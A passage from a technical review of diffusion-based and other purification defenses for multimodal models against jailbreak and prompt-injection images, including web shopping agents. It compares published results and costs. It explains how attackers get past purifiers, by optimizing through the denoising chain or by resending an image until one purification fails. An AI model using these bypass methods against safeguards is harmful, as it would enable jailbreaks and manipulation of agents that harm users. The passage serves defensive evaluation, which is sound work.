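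These differences are approximate. The category figures for LLaVA-CoT give a slightly lower overall average than the paper prints, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong. The perturbations may also have come from a different model, in which case ones computed for R1-Onevision could have had a larger effect. But in the first column, which doesn't depend on the perturbation, R1-Onevision gave a harmful answer about two-thirds of the time, even though the image contained nothing for a purifier to remove.

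Defenses that examine the picture and the text together have done better on MM-SafetyBench. On MiniGPT-4, *DefenSee* reports attack success rates of 1.7% with typed words, 1.6% with generated pictures and 0.9% with both. The undefended model and every other defense in that comparison had rates above 10%. The detailed results did not include DiffPure.

### Attacks on the picture and the text together

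BAP combines an image perturbation that works with many requests and text that ChatGPT has rewritten to be more persuasive. DiffPure removes only the perturbation, but this can be enough if the model needs both to comply. On Gemini, BAP succeeded about 41% of the time, and DiffPure reduced this to between 1.4% and 2.7%. Gemini still received the rewritten text unchanged but nearly always refused it. The safety prompt, which left the perturbation in place, also reduced success rates to about 2%.

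The open models were less reliable at refusing harmful requests once the perturbation was gone. With DiffPure, BAP still succeeded 32.5% of the time on LLaVA, 22.8% on MiniGPT-4 and 25.3% on InstructBLIP. With the safety prompt instead, the rates were slightly lower on all three. Using both reduced the rate to 11.8% on LLaVA, but only to 16.1% on MiniGPT-4 and 19.3% on InstructBLIP. A harmful request can therefore pass through the purifier and still fail, and how often it succeeds depends on the model's own training.

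The tests in *UniGuard* combined a perturbed image with sentence openings that invite toxic continuations. When the perturbation had no size limit, 81.6% of LLaVA-1.5's answers were toxic without a defense and 40.4% with DiffPure. Slight blurring gave 39.0% and compression 37.7%, so the diffusion model had no advantage over much simpler processing. When the perturbation was limited to 64/255, the rates with DiffPure and blurring were about the same, at 30.3% and 31.5%.

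SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly alters copies of the user's text, reduced the rate only to 77.9%. It failed because it doesn't change the image, which contained the attack, just as DiffPure failed against GCG and AutoDAN because it doesn't change the text.

UniGuard changes both the image and the text prompt. It adds the same noise pattern to every uploaded image, and this pattern is optimized to make harmful text less likely. The text addition is either an optimized string or a plain instruction to avoid harmful content. The image change alone reduced the toxicity rate to 38.8%, the text change alone to 56.2%, and both together to 25.2%.

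The paper's main tables have no result for an unattacked picture, so the 40.4% after DiffPure could include a good deal of toxicity that the sentence openings caused on their own. The breakdown suggests this, since purification cut the share of answers containing a threat from 40.6% to 3.4%, but 30.9% of answers contained profanity afterward.

### The three parts of BlueSuffix

BlueSuffix combines a diffusion purifier for the image with two defenses for the text. With all three, the success rate of VAA, ImgJP, GCG and AutoDAN was zero on every model. BAP still succeeded 4.7% of the time on LLaVA, 9.4% on MiniGPT-4, 6.8% on InstructBLIP and less than 0.5% on Gemini. The zeros don't rule out occasional successes, because an attack with a true success rate of up to about 3% could still fail on all 100 prompts. For VAA, which was tested on 40 prompts, the limit is about 7%.

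Unlike a diffusion purifier, the second part, the text purifier, uses a language model (either GPT-4o or Llama 3) to decide whether the user's question might hide a security or ethical risk. It returns a harmless question unchanged. If it suspects a risk, it rewrites the question to make the danger more obvious, so that the main model will refuse. In the example from the paper's appendix, the rewritten prompt repeats the attack and adds a warning that the request may be malicious.

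Zhao and colleagues say that the text purifier and suffix leave the meaning intact, and GPT-4o rated the original and processed prompts 4.8 out of 5 for similarity. But on that scale, two texts get full marks if they share a major idea or context. A warning about a request could qualify, so the score does not show that the user is still asking for the same thing.

The third part is a small language model, GPT-2, that writes a short suffix for the rewritten prompt. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning to maximize

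$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi(\cdot\,|\,\hat x_t)}\big[R(y)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,\hat x_t)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\,|\,\hat x_t)\big)$$

Here x̂_t is the rewritten prompt, s is the suffix, π is the model in training, and π^ref is a frozen copy of the original GPT-2. The multimodal model's answer is y, and a judge model gives it a reward R of 1 if it is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. The second term penalizes suffixes that the original GPT-2 would be unlikely to generate, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

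The researchers tested the parts of the defense separately on the MM-SafetyBench questions with LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and Gemini. The text purifier and the suffix gave similar protection alone and much more together. Replacing the suffix with the image purifier made the result worse, so the suffix contributed more than the image purifier did. Some of the text purifier's rewritten prompts were stronger jailbreaks than the originals, even with the image purifier running.

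According to Zhao and colleagues, the suffix helps because it uses information from both the picture and the text. As evidence, they estimated the mutual information between the model's inputs and its output, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. The estimate rose from 4.37 to 4.47 when they included the suffix. But adding an input can never lower the true mutual information, so one would expect a small rise from almost any suffix. Also, GPT-2 receives only the text in operation, so the picture can influence the suffix only through the rewards during training.

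The test on RedTeam-2K, a second set of harmful requests, is better evidence that BlueSuffix works, because the suffix model was trained only on BAP attacks built from MM-SafetyBench topics and on LLaVA's answers. The table gives the rate of harmful answers to plain requests with an unattacked picture and to the same requests under BAP.

| Model | Plain request | Plain request, BlueSuffix | BAP | BAP, BlueSuffix |
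|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.8% | 8.0% | 80.2% | 7.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 29.2% | 17.0% | 82.2% | 14.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 30.1% | 10.1% | 77.1% | 9.6% |

The first column is the benign baseline, the best result we could expect from perfectly purifying the picture. BlueSuffix went well below it on all three models, which was possible only because it also changed the text. Once BlueSuffix had processed the input, it made little difference whether the request had started as a BAP attack.

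The BlueSuffix defense modestly reduced the share of 500 harmless prompts that LLaVA answered satisfactorily, from 81.6% to 78.0%, as judged by GPT-4o.

The test against an informed attacker was weaker because the attack did not compute gradients through the purifier, the method that caused most of DiffPure's losses on classifiers. The researchers instead applied BAP again to inputs that BlueSuffix had already processed, and BAP's success rate on LLaVA rose only from 4.7% to 5.6%.

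### Adding noise to the prompt and rebuilding it

DiffTextPure, described in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), applies the idea behind DiffPure to text. It randomly changes words in the prompt and has a denoising model reconstruct the original. As with images, the ideal reconstruction follows Bayes' rule, so it favors text that is likely in itself and could have produced the corrupted version. A meaningless string like those GCG adds has very low probability as text, so the denoiser is unlikely to restore it.

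A harmful request in ordinary English is much more likely text than an attack string, so purification can leave it in place. In one example from the paper, DiffTextPure destroyed most of the attack string but left a clear request for a death threat, which the target model then had to refuse itself. In a second example, the denoiser made the request harmless by changing "hack into" to "log into". According to the paper, this happens because harmful requests are usually missing from the denoiser's training data.

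The second example shows that a text purifier can do something an image purifier can't, but the text purifier does it by changing what the user asked. It could make the same substitution for someone asking what to do after a stranger hacked into their account.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of text defenses, examines this limit with Self-Denoised Smoothing, which corrupts and rebuilds several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. The defense can help only if rebuilding removes the attack while keeping the prompt's meaning. If the meaning itself is harmful, preserving it also preserves the attack. In the audit, the defense pushed vulnerable models toward middling results, which the paper describes as adding noise rather than protection.

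Another defense in the audit had a similar problem. It deletes words from a prompt and screens the rest, in order to uncover a plainly harmful request. In 283 records, no deletion produced a request that the filter would catch, and 91 of these records were successful jailbreaks that the defense missed.

*CoDefend* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) modifies both the picture and the text. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion on pairs of attacked and clean pictures, with the instruction to remove adversarial noise and preserve the details. A second model, based on LLaMA-2, writes a prefix for the user's question. They tested the defense only on captioning and questions about pictures.

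DiffPure already reduced the success of the targeted attacks to zero, as it had in the prompt injection tests. CoDefend's advantage was that the model answered more questions correctly after purification. For BLIP-2, a small multimodal model, accuracy under the kind of attack used in training was 31.3% without a defense, 46.9% with DiffPure and 62.5% with the fine-tuned purifier. Adding the prefix raised it to 65.6%. The percentages suggest that the test had 32 questions, so this last gain would be one more correct answer.

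The prefix was less reliable against attacks that the system hadn't seen in training. On BLIP, an earlier model, adding the prefix lowered accuracy by six to eight points under all three unseen attacks, compared with the purifier alone.

Zhu and colleagues mention jailbreaks as a threat to multimodal models, but their results don't show whether CoDefend would stop them. They chose the training prefixes to make BLIP and BLIP-2 more likely to answer questions correctly, and answering more accurately does not necessarily make a model more likely to refuse a harmful request.

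## What purification costs in lost text, lost detail and time

An operator can't tell in advance which pictures somebody has attacked, so a purifier has to process all of them, and honest users bear most of the resulting loss of accuracy and time. Purification lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by a few points. With multimodal models, the loss depends on what the user asks. DiffPure does little harm to answers about the main object in a photograph, but in one comparison the share of correct answers to questions about words in the photograph fell from 37.1% to 20.9%. Purification also takes from about two to 17 seconds per picture, depending on the hardware and the noise level.

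### Why a class label survives and a price doesn't

A classifier with a thousand classes needs only about ten bits of information to choose a label, and a photograph of a dog contains that information many times over. If the purifier smooths the fur, the classifier can still recognize the dog by its ears and outline. The digits on a price tag lack this redundancy. A 3 differs from an 8 by only a stroke or two, and usually nothing else in the picture shows which digit it was. The diffusion model fills in lost detail with something typical, so it may produce the wrong digit.

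*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, which introduces DiffCAP, runs the same version of DiffPure on several tasks, which allows a fair comparison. The first two rows of the table show results for classification with CLIP, and the others show results from LLaVA-1.5. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Task | Ordinary picture | Ordinary picture, DiffPure | Attacked picture | Attacked picture, DiffPure |
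|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in 101 categories (CalTech101) | 83.3 | 83.6 | 0.0 | 83.1 |
| Drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 87.9 | 81.0 | 0.0 | 79.7 |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 74.5 | 67.3 | 0.0 | 66.0 |
| Questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) | 37.1 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 22.2 |
| Captions (COCO) | 115.5 | 106.5 | 3.1 | 105.0 |
| Captions (Flickr30k) | 77.5 | 65.5 | 1.0 | 63.2 |

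The first four rows show the percentage of correct answers. The caption scores use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones and can exceed 100.

Purification does the most damage when a model has to read text in an image. LLaVA lost 44% of its correct answers on TextVQA but only 10% on general questions, which is close to the 8% that CLIP lost on ImageNet-R. OpenFlamingo, an older multimodal model, lost 43% on TextVQA. Each task used 500 pictures, so the TextVQA losses are too large to be due to chance.

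The added noise is probably not the main cause of the lost text. Judging by the figures, DiffPure ran at t* = 0.075 here, which adds noise of about 33 pixel levels, too little to hide black letters on white. Resizing the picture and redrawing the letters could easily damage the text more.

DiffPure removed the attacks. With it, scores on attacked pictures are within about two points of scores on ordinary ones. Whether it is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. On TextVQA, LLaVA would answer more questions correctly with DiffPure than without it only if more than 42% of the pictures were attacked. On general questions, the threshold is about 10%. This calculation counts every wrong answer equally, which is too simple for jailbreaks because one harmful answer may matter more than many misread signs.

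### A wrong total for two bottles of wine

Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in *Localize and Neutralize*, their 2026 study of pictures that carry injected instructions. DiffPure had an attack success rate of 0%, the lowest of the defenses they compared. The rate was also 0% for pictures that work with many prompts, even with no limit on the perturbation, and for attacks confined to a patch of the picture.

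Purifying images with DiffPure markedly lowered scores on MM-Vet, a benchmark of questions about pictures, most of all in its reading category. The paper shows these scores only in a chart, without the numbers, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

One picture in the benchmark lists wines with their prices, and the question is what a bottle of Merlot and a bottle of Cabernet cost together. The prices are $139.99 and $109.99. The undefended model gave the correct total, $249.98, but with the purified picture it gave $233.98. Another picture gives drawing instructions, and the user asks what to draw in the fourth step. The correct answer is a nose, but with the purified picture the model's answer was "you should draw a picture".

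The first error is more troubling for an operator because the user can't tell from the answer, $233.98, that the model couldn't read the list. The vague reply about the drawing at least gives the user a reason to look again.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the purifier and optimized each picture against the multimodal model alone. The researchers also ran attacks that accounted for a defense, but only against their own method, and they left DiffPure out of their jailbreak tests. The 0% therefore applies to grey-box attackers who wanted a particular output and can't be assumed to hold for jailbreaks.

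### Removing a few image tokens instead

Zhang and colleagues propose Gradient Token Masking (GTM), which leaves the pixels alone. They had blanked out short runs of visual tokens in attacked pictures and found that most runs made no difference, while a few stopped the attack. GTM tries to find those few. It computes h₁, the vector in the model's last layer from which the model predicts the first word of its answer, and gives each image token e_j the score

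$$s_j = \big\|\nabla_{e_j}\,\|h_1\|_2\big\|_2$$

Each token's score measures how much a small change to the token would change the length of h₁. GTM sets the 5% of tokens with the highest scores to zero, and the model then answers as usual.

This reduced the average success rate of the main injection attacks to between 0% and 1.6%, nearly as low as with DiffPure. Zhang and colleagues say almost no usefulness was lost, but an appendix reports a larger loss. On Qwen2-VL, the MM-Vet score fell from 62.3 to 56.8. On HR-Bench-4K, which asks about tiny objects in images of about 4,000 by 4,000 pixels, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. According to their chart, DiffPure still scored much lower on MM-Vet.

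GTM also has weaknesses. When the first word the attacker wanted was the one the model would have used anyway, 24.6% of attacks still succeeded. Attackers who optimized jailbreak images with GTM in place succeeded 19.1% of the time with a budget of 32/256 and 31.8% with 64/256, compared with less than 1% for attackers who didn't account for it. GTM also requires the model's weights, so an operator who rents a model through an online service can't use it, whereas DiffPure requires only the image.

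### How DiffCAP decides when to stop

DiffCAP adds noise to an image only until a vision encoder's output nearly stops changing. In each round, it raises the diffusion time by 0.01 and compares the encoder's new embedding (the list of numbers it outputs) with the previous one. It measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Once the similarity reaches 0.96, DiffCAP stops adding noise, and the diffusion model removes the noise.

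The researchers calibrated the threshold of 0.96 on 100 pairs of clean and attacked pictures. They added noise to both pictures in each pair until the similarity scores of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, then took the average. DiffCAP therefore needs some examples of attacks, unlike DiffPure. The exact threshold seems to matter little, since calibration gave 0.95 for color photographs and 0.97 for black-and-white sketches, and accuracy on attacked pictures changed by less than three points over that range.

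A stable embedding is only indirect evidence that the perturbation has lost its effect. Embeddings also stop changing when noise has hidden the whole picture, because heavily noised pictures look much alike. The rule works in practice because it usually triggers long before that point, and DiffCAP typically stopped well short of t* = 0.075.

### What the recovery theorem covers

The paper supports the method with a theorem about a "recovery region". In plain words, suppose that a classifier recognizes the clean picture more often than not under any amount of noise. Then there is a diffusion time after which it also recognizes the attacked picture, because the noise has become large compared with the perturbation. The proof applies the randomized smoothing bound from Cohen and colleagues, and the time depends on

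$$M=\log\left(1+\Big(\frac{2\,\|\epsilon_{adv}\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)}\Big)^2\right)$$

where ε_adv is the perturbation, p₁ a lower limit on how often the noisy clean picture gets the correct label, and p₂ an upper limit for any other label. A larger perturbation or a less certain classifier makes M larger and the required time later.

The theorem's assumptions are far from the experimental conditions. The classifier has to recognize the noisy picture at every diffusion time up to 1, when less than 1% of the contrast remains. The theorem also requires M to be no larger than the starting value of the noise schedule, which is 0.1. M is about 2.1 for a classifier that is right 99% of the time and a perturbation that moves every value in a 224-by-224 picture by 2/255, the smallest budget in the paper.

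That second condition is stricter than necessary for the proof. Without it, the recovery region in the same example starts, by the formula, at a diffusion time of 0.45, at least six times later than DiffCAP normally stops. The theorem also covers only the noisy picture. It does not show that denoising, the step where text gets lost, brings back the right content. The method may have come from the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain why so little noise is enough.

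### DiffCAP against DiffPure

The measurements are more persuasive. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's scores with each purifier, using the same tasks and the same attacks as before.

| Task | No purifier, ordinary picture | DiffPure, ordinary / attacked | DiffCAP, ordinary / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.5 | 106.5 / 105.0 | 120.4 / 116.9 |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.5 | 65.5 / 63.2 | 75.0 / 72.1 |
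| VQAv2 | 74.5 | 67.3 / 66.0 | 70.3 / 68.5 |
| TextVQA | 37.1 | 20.9 / 22.2 | 28.3 / 28.9 |

DiffCAP scored higher than DiffPure in every comparison. It recovered most of the captioning performance lost with DiffPure, and on COCO it scored above the model without a purifier, which may be chance. On TextVQA it recovered about half of the loss. The remaining nine-point loss suggests that lighter noise alone won't preserve small print.

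DiffPure also alters pictures more than DiffCAP does. On attacked COCO pictures, the typical error relative to the clean original was about 14 pixel levels with DiffPure and 8 with DiffCAP. Their LPIPS scores were 0.30 and 0.20. Differences below 0.05 on that measure are hard to notice, so somebody comparing the purified pictures with the originals side by side would probably see the changes from either method.

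With a trainable form of JPEG compression, TextVQA accuracy was 34.6% on ordinary pictures and 27.2% under a 2/255 attack, better than the 20.9% and 22.0% with DiffPure. But the compression gave almost no protection at 16/255, the usual starting point for jailbreak images. At that strength, LLaVA's COCO captions scored 5.0 with the compression, 100.0 with DiffPure and 109.7 with DiffCAP.

The paper also tests attackers who know about DiffCAP, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 pictures per dataset. LLaVA's caption score on COCO fell only from 122.2 to 114.9, and its TextVQA accuracy from 25.1% to 21.7%. But the attack used BPDA, the crude gradient approximation that had made GDMP look much stronger than it was, so how well DiffCAP resists a stronger attack is still unknown.

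### The jailbreak test in the appendix

In a small jailbreak test in DiffCAP's appendix, purification brought MiniGPT-4's harmful answers back to about the level for a clean picture. For attack budgets above 4/255, the researchers made DiffCAP continue to a diffusion time of at least 0.04, even if its stopping rule would have ended purification sooner. An operator worried about jailbreak images would have to apply that minimum to every upload, because the operator can't know an attacker's budget. That minimum may explain why LLaVA's TextVQA accuracy on ordinary pictures was lower in the 8/255 experiments (25.1%) than in the main ones (28.3%), although the lower figure comes from only 100 pictures.

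The researchers did not run DiffPure on the same prompts, so the test can't show whether the gentler purifier, which allows better captions, is less safe than DiffPure.

### Seconds per picture

Nie and colleagues wrote in 2022 that DiffPure's running time makes it "inapplicable to the real-time tasks". They also listed a second main limitation, that it can't correct color changes. On a V100, a data-center graphics processor from 2017, processing one ImageNet picture took 5.6 seconds at t* = 0.05 and 17.1 seconds at t* = 0.15, compared with 0.06 seconds for the classifier alone. The time rises in proportion to t* because a larger t* requires more denoising steps, and each step runs the whole network once, which takes about 0.11 seconds.

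Purification runs faster on newer hardware. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports 9.0 seconds for DiffPure on an A100, the V100's successor, and *NADD* reports 4.1 seconds for 100 steps on an H100, one generation later. In the DiffCAP comparison on an A100, DiffPure took 2.3 seconds with half the noise level that Nie and colleagues used for ImageNet, while DiffCAP took 1.1 seconds. Checking the embedding added about ten milliseconds per round, far less than the time saved by running fewer denoising steps.

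Choosing the noise separately for each picture can make purification slower. The sample-specific method first has to estimate how unusual the picture is, which raised DiffPure's time on ImageNet from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds. The method also raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.3% on ordinary pictures and from 30.3% to 33.7% under attack.

Delay is easier to accept in a chatbot than in a classifier because a chatbot is already slow. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on consumer graphics cards, a multimodal model took 3.3 seconds to answer without a defense, 7.2 seconds with DiffPure and 3.5 seconds with GTM. DiffPure roughly doubled the chatbot's response time, but it had made Nie and colleagues' classifier up to 276 times slower. DiffPure also raised the chatbot's memory use from 15.7 to 18.3 gibibytes.

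These figures are for small pictures. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that resolution largely determines how long a diffusion purifier takes. Lin and colleagues, who work with web pages, purify the input in overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels to avoid shrinking it. With their spacing, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels needs 25 tiles.

### Faster purifiers

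The simplest way to save time is to take fewer denoising steps with a solver called DDIM, which usually adds no random noise during denoising. This can weaken the defense considerably. On video, *VideoPure* (2025) found that switching DiffPure to DDIM cut the time from 37.8 to 3.0 seconds but lowered the average defense score from 70.6% to 49.8%. On CIFAR-10, the sample-specific paper measured a drop in DiffPure's robust accuracy from 48.0% to 37.5%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose slightly, from 89.7% to 91.5%, so testing only on those would not reveal the weaker defense.

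*NADD* uses a newer type of diffusion model that needs only 29 steps. It adds more noise than DiffPure and corrects the picture during denoising so that it stays close to the uploaded one. Purifying an ImageNet picture took 1.08 seconds on an H100. The advertised 47-fold speedup is relative to a purifier by Lee and Kim that processes each picture eight times. NADD is about four times faster than DiffPure. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 44.2% under AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found to be a weak test of randomized purifiers.

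Distillation goes further by training a network to do in one or a few steps what a diffusion model does in many. *DBLP* (2025) reports 0.2 seconds per picture. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) reports 0.1 seconds in a single step and a robust accuracy of 74.2% on ImageNet. This accuracy is higher than the 67.8% DiffPure achieved on ordinary ImageNet pictures in 2022, so differences in the classifier and the attack probably account for much of the gap with *NADD*.

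A chatbot user would hardly notice a delay of a tenth of a second. Lost text is harder to fix than the delay, because the one-step network still has to invent whatever detail the noise destroyed, and the 2024 paper warns that an earlier family of fast models often produces blurry pictures. Faster purification also helps the attacker. Computing exact gradients through DiffPure's long chain of steps took a lot of computation. *NADD* lists the ability to compute them in full as a benefit of its shorter chain because it makes testing easier, but this also helps an attacker who has a copy of the purifier.

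## Web agents and attackers who expect a purifier

A web agent is a multimodal model that reads a page and acts on it, for example by choosing a product. A stranger may supply one of the pictures on the page even if the agent's operator and user are both honest. In a November 2026 test on a shopping agent, a diffusion purifier kept 85.0% of the agent's choices correct against attackers who didn't know about it, and JPEG compression kept 40.0%. When attackers optimized their pictures through the purifier, at most 57.5% of the choices stayed correct. On a chatbot, an attacker can also resend the same picture until one purification fails.

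### A shop page with five products

Lin and colleagues built their agent on Qwen3-VL-8B and tested it with a protocol they call AgenticPure. The agent had to answer TextVQA questions about the words in photographs and choose products on a shopping page. Each shopping page was 960 by 540 pixels, with a search box that named a product above five cards, each with a photo, a number, a price and a rating. Without an attack, the agent chose the card that showed the named product on 93% of pages.

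The attacker plays a seller who wants the agent to pick the wrong card. The attacker can change only the photo on that card, by up to 64/255. People can see a change of that size, but two annotators recognized the products in the perturbed photos at least as well as in clean ones. The attacker knows the agent's model and task but not the purifier. In the TextVQA tests, the attacker changes the whole photograph by up to 8/255 and succeeds if the answers get worse.

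For each shop page, the researchers prepared eight attack photos, five with smooth perturbations and three optimized to survive the processing that websites apply to uploads, such as compression and resizing. They scored each defense on the photo that worked best against it. Without a defense, at least one of the eight photos made the agent choose the seller's product on 43 of 60 pages.

### Reading at the picture's own resolution

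The main purifier in the study was Divide-and-Conquer (DC), a relative of DiffPure. It adds more noise (t = 0.4) to the regions the main model attends to most than to the rest of the picture (t = 0.2). The original version runs its network 200 times, while a fast version, DC-4, runs it four times. DC-4 did about as well on the shop pages and took 1.05 seconds per purification instead of 45.57.

DC normally shrinks each picture to 256 by 256 pixels, the size its diffusion model works with. On TextVQA, DC-4 with this resizing lowered the agent's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 35.7 percentage points. When the researchers cut the pictures into overlapping tiles and purified them at their original resolution, accuracy fell by only 4.0 points. The drop was 41.5 points with resizing and 5.9 with tiles on a separate set of 1,000 questions, and 16.5 and 3.0 points on shop pages. Much of the damage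 to text in earlier tests of purifiers may therefore have come from the resizing.

The 4.0-point loss is a best case. The researchers purified each photograph 20 times, had the agent answer each time, and took the most common answer. With a single purification, the average loss was 10.8 points. One purification took 1.41 seconds on an H100, so 20 in a row take about 28 seconds, and the agent also has to answer 20 times.

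The loss also depends on the agent's model. The researchers repeated the test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where resizing caused a loss of 58.8 points, 32.3 more than DC-4 did at native resolution. DC-4 alone must therefore have caused a loss of about 26 points. Native resolution was much better than resizing on both models, but the purifier still seriously harmed reading on the older one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Attackers who don't know about the purifier

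A defense can look robust simply because it destroys more of the picture. Lin and colleagues therefore compared DC-4 with three simpler methods: JPEG compression at quality 60, rounding the colors to three bits, and adding a little random noise. Each was set to do no more harm to ordinary shop pages than DC-4 did. Against the three photos built to survive web processing, 85.0% of the agent's choices were correct with DC-4, compared with 40.0% with the best of the simpler methods.

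Against all eight photos, DC-4 scored 87.5%. Adding attacks can't really make the test easier, so the 2.5-point difference roughly indicates how much the purifier's randomness moves these scores. With only 60 pages, the statistical uncertainty is about eight points either way. The result held up on 273 new pages, where DC-4 scored 83.2% and the best simple method 44.0%.

The gap narrows if the website itself shrinks and compresses the seller's photo before the agent sees it. DC-4 then keeps 90.8% and the best simple method 68.3%. The gap also narrows if the operator accepts more harm to ordinary pages and compresses harder. JPEG at quality 10 keeps 68.3%, with 7.5 points of harm to ordinary pages. A plain diffusion purifier at t = 0.3 still does better, keeping 88.3% with 7.0 points of harm.

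The more sophisticated parts of the newer purifiers contributed little. When the researchers switched off DC-4's attention mask, its score fell from 87.5% to 84.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. A purifier that applied a single noise level of 0.2 to the whole page scored 85.0%.

The sample-specific purifier, which estimates a noise level for each picture, kept only 56.7%. A fixed level of 0.175 kept 75.0% and did the same harm to ordinary pages. On attacked pages, the estimated level averaged 0.048. By DiffPure's formula, that means noise of about 21 pixel levels, while the perturbation could reach 64. The estimator evidently failed to distinguish the smooth perturbations from ordinary content, since adding one to the photos raised its estimate by only about 1%.

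DiffCAP did worst. It barely reduced the agent's performance on ordinary pictures, but under attack it kept only 30.0% of choices correct, compared with at most 28.3% without a defense. DiffCAP's developers had tested much smaller perturbations. Yet even at 8/255 on TextVQA, it kept only 60.6% of answers correct, compared with 87.6% for DC-4 and 22.8% without a defense. Purifying gently enough to preserve captions and small print seems to weaken the protection.

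Lin and colleagues found that the dangerous part of a page is also the useful part, so a purifier can't treat one and leave the other alone. When they blanked out the photo of the requested product, the agent's accuracy fell to 21%, about what it would get by guessing among five cards. Purifying only the product photos reduced accuracy as much as purifying the whole page. On TextVQA, attacks confined to the letters succeeded on 64% of 50 pictures, while attacks on an equally large area elsewhere succeeded on 5% of 21. The attacks on the letters had received extra rounds of optimization, but with equal optimization their success rate was still 50%.

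### Attackers who optimize through the purifier

In the next experiment, the attacker knew the defense. For each page, the attack updated the seller's photo 60 times, using gradients computed through every denoising step. It produced two versions of the photo, one with a pixel-level perturbation and one with a smooth perturbation. The researchers scored each page on the most damaging of three photos, these two and the one from the earlier test.

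| Defense | Accuracy lost on ordinary pages | Correct choices, attacker unaware | Correct choices, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ (more noise) | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Fixed noise level, t = 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |

With JPEG or random noise, the agent scored well below the 20% it would get by picking cards at random, because the attack pushes it toward one particular card. DC-4 lost 30 points but still did better than the simple methods had against attackers who didn't expect a purifier. On a smaller set of 20 pages, the sample-specific purifier fell from 45% to 30% and DiffCAP from 25% to 10%.

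The most useful result for an operator is that of DC-4+, which uses a noise level of 0.3 instead of 0.2 outside the regions the model attends to. The extra noise improved the defense by 23 points against attackers who knew about the purifier, but by less than two points against those who didn't. It also lowered accuracy by two more points, so an operator who tuned the purifier on ordinary attack images would have seen no reason to use it.

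Lin and colleagues treat the diffusion results in the last column as upper bounds, since a better attack could lower them. They checked this on 20 pages by running the attack three times as long and restarting it once. The purifier with the fixed noise level lost another 15 points, and DC-4 lost 2.5. They report no such check for DC-4+, so part of its lead may exist only because 60 updates were too few. In the classifier tests of *DiffBreak*, smooth perturbations brought DiffPure close to 0%, and the shop results don't rule out a stronger attack doing the same here.

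All these attacks change a model's choice or answer, and none tests whether the model refuses a harmful request. The shopper's request is harmless, but a jailbreak includes a harmful request that remains after purification. A robust accuracy of 85% on shop pages therefore doesn't mean that purification would stop 85% of jailbreak images.

*PureProof*, a CVPR 2026 paper, reports that targeted attacks on several multimodal models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, can survive diffusion purification. An attack counted as successful if the model described something other than what the picture showed, so this is also evidence about wrong answers and does not test refusals.

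### Sending the same picture again

A purifier that draws new random numbers for every upload gives a chatbot user a new chance with every upload. Suppose that one particular jailbreak image gets through 5% of the time. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

The attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries, and a 95% chance in 59. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the purifier and can tell from the answer whether a try has worked.

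Resending an image helps the attacker only if the 5% is the failure rate for each individual image. A benchmark could also report 5% because one image in twenty gets through every time and the others never do. Tests that purify each image once give the same result in both cases, although the risk to a service that doesn't limit attempts is very different.

Chatbots add randomness of their own, because they usually sample their answers. Suppose that a model complies with a certain request 1% of the time when the picture is ordinary and 80% of the time when the perturbation survives. If the perturbation survives 5% of purifications, a single try succeeds with probability

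$$0.05\times 0.80+0.95\times 0.01\approx 0.05$$

At least one of ten tries then succeeds about 40% of the time, compared with the 10% that would succeed without an attack image. Because repetition raises the benign baseline too, a fair test of a purifier has to allow the same number of tries with an ordinary picture.

A dishonest seller only has to post the photo once, because every agent that opens the page purifies it separately. If the attack survives 5% of purifications, about 50 of every 1,000 visiting agents choose the wrong product.

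To keep an attacker from getting extra chances by resending a picture, an operator could try computing the purifier's random numbers from the picture and a secret key. The same file would then always produce the same purified image. But the attacker could get new random numbers by changing one pixel by one step, so this only stops people who resend an identical file. Limiting attempts per account is more promising, provided that the attacker can't easily open more accounts.

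For classifiers, the standard remedy is a majority vote over several purified copies. This also suits the shopping agent, which answers with one of five product numbers. For DC-4, Lin and colleagues combined four purifications per page by averaging the model's scores for the five cards. Voting also works for short answers, such as a price on a sign, where the same words recur.

A chatbot's free-text answers have no such obvious majority, so a second model would have to label each one as harmful or harmless, and the majority label would decide the outcome, as in randomized smoothing for multimodal models. If each copy has a 5% failure rate and the second model labels every answer correctly, the chance that at least three of five answers are harmful is about 0.1%. The chance of this happening at least once in ten tries is about 1%.

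That looks like a large improvement, but it needs five purifications and five complete answers for every message, and most of the benefit comes from the judge. A judge that reliably recognizes harmful answers could screen a single answer before the user sees it, and would also catch harmful answers to requests without a perturbation. Voting makes more sense if the judge is unreliable, though the judge may well repeat its mistakes from one answer to the next.

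### Who controls the path to the model

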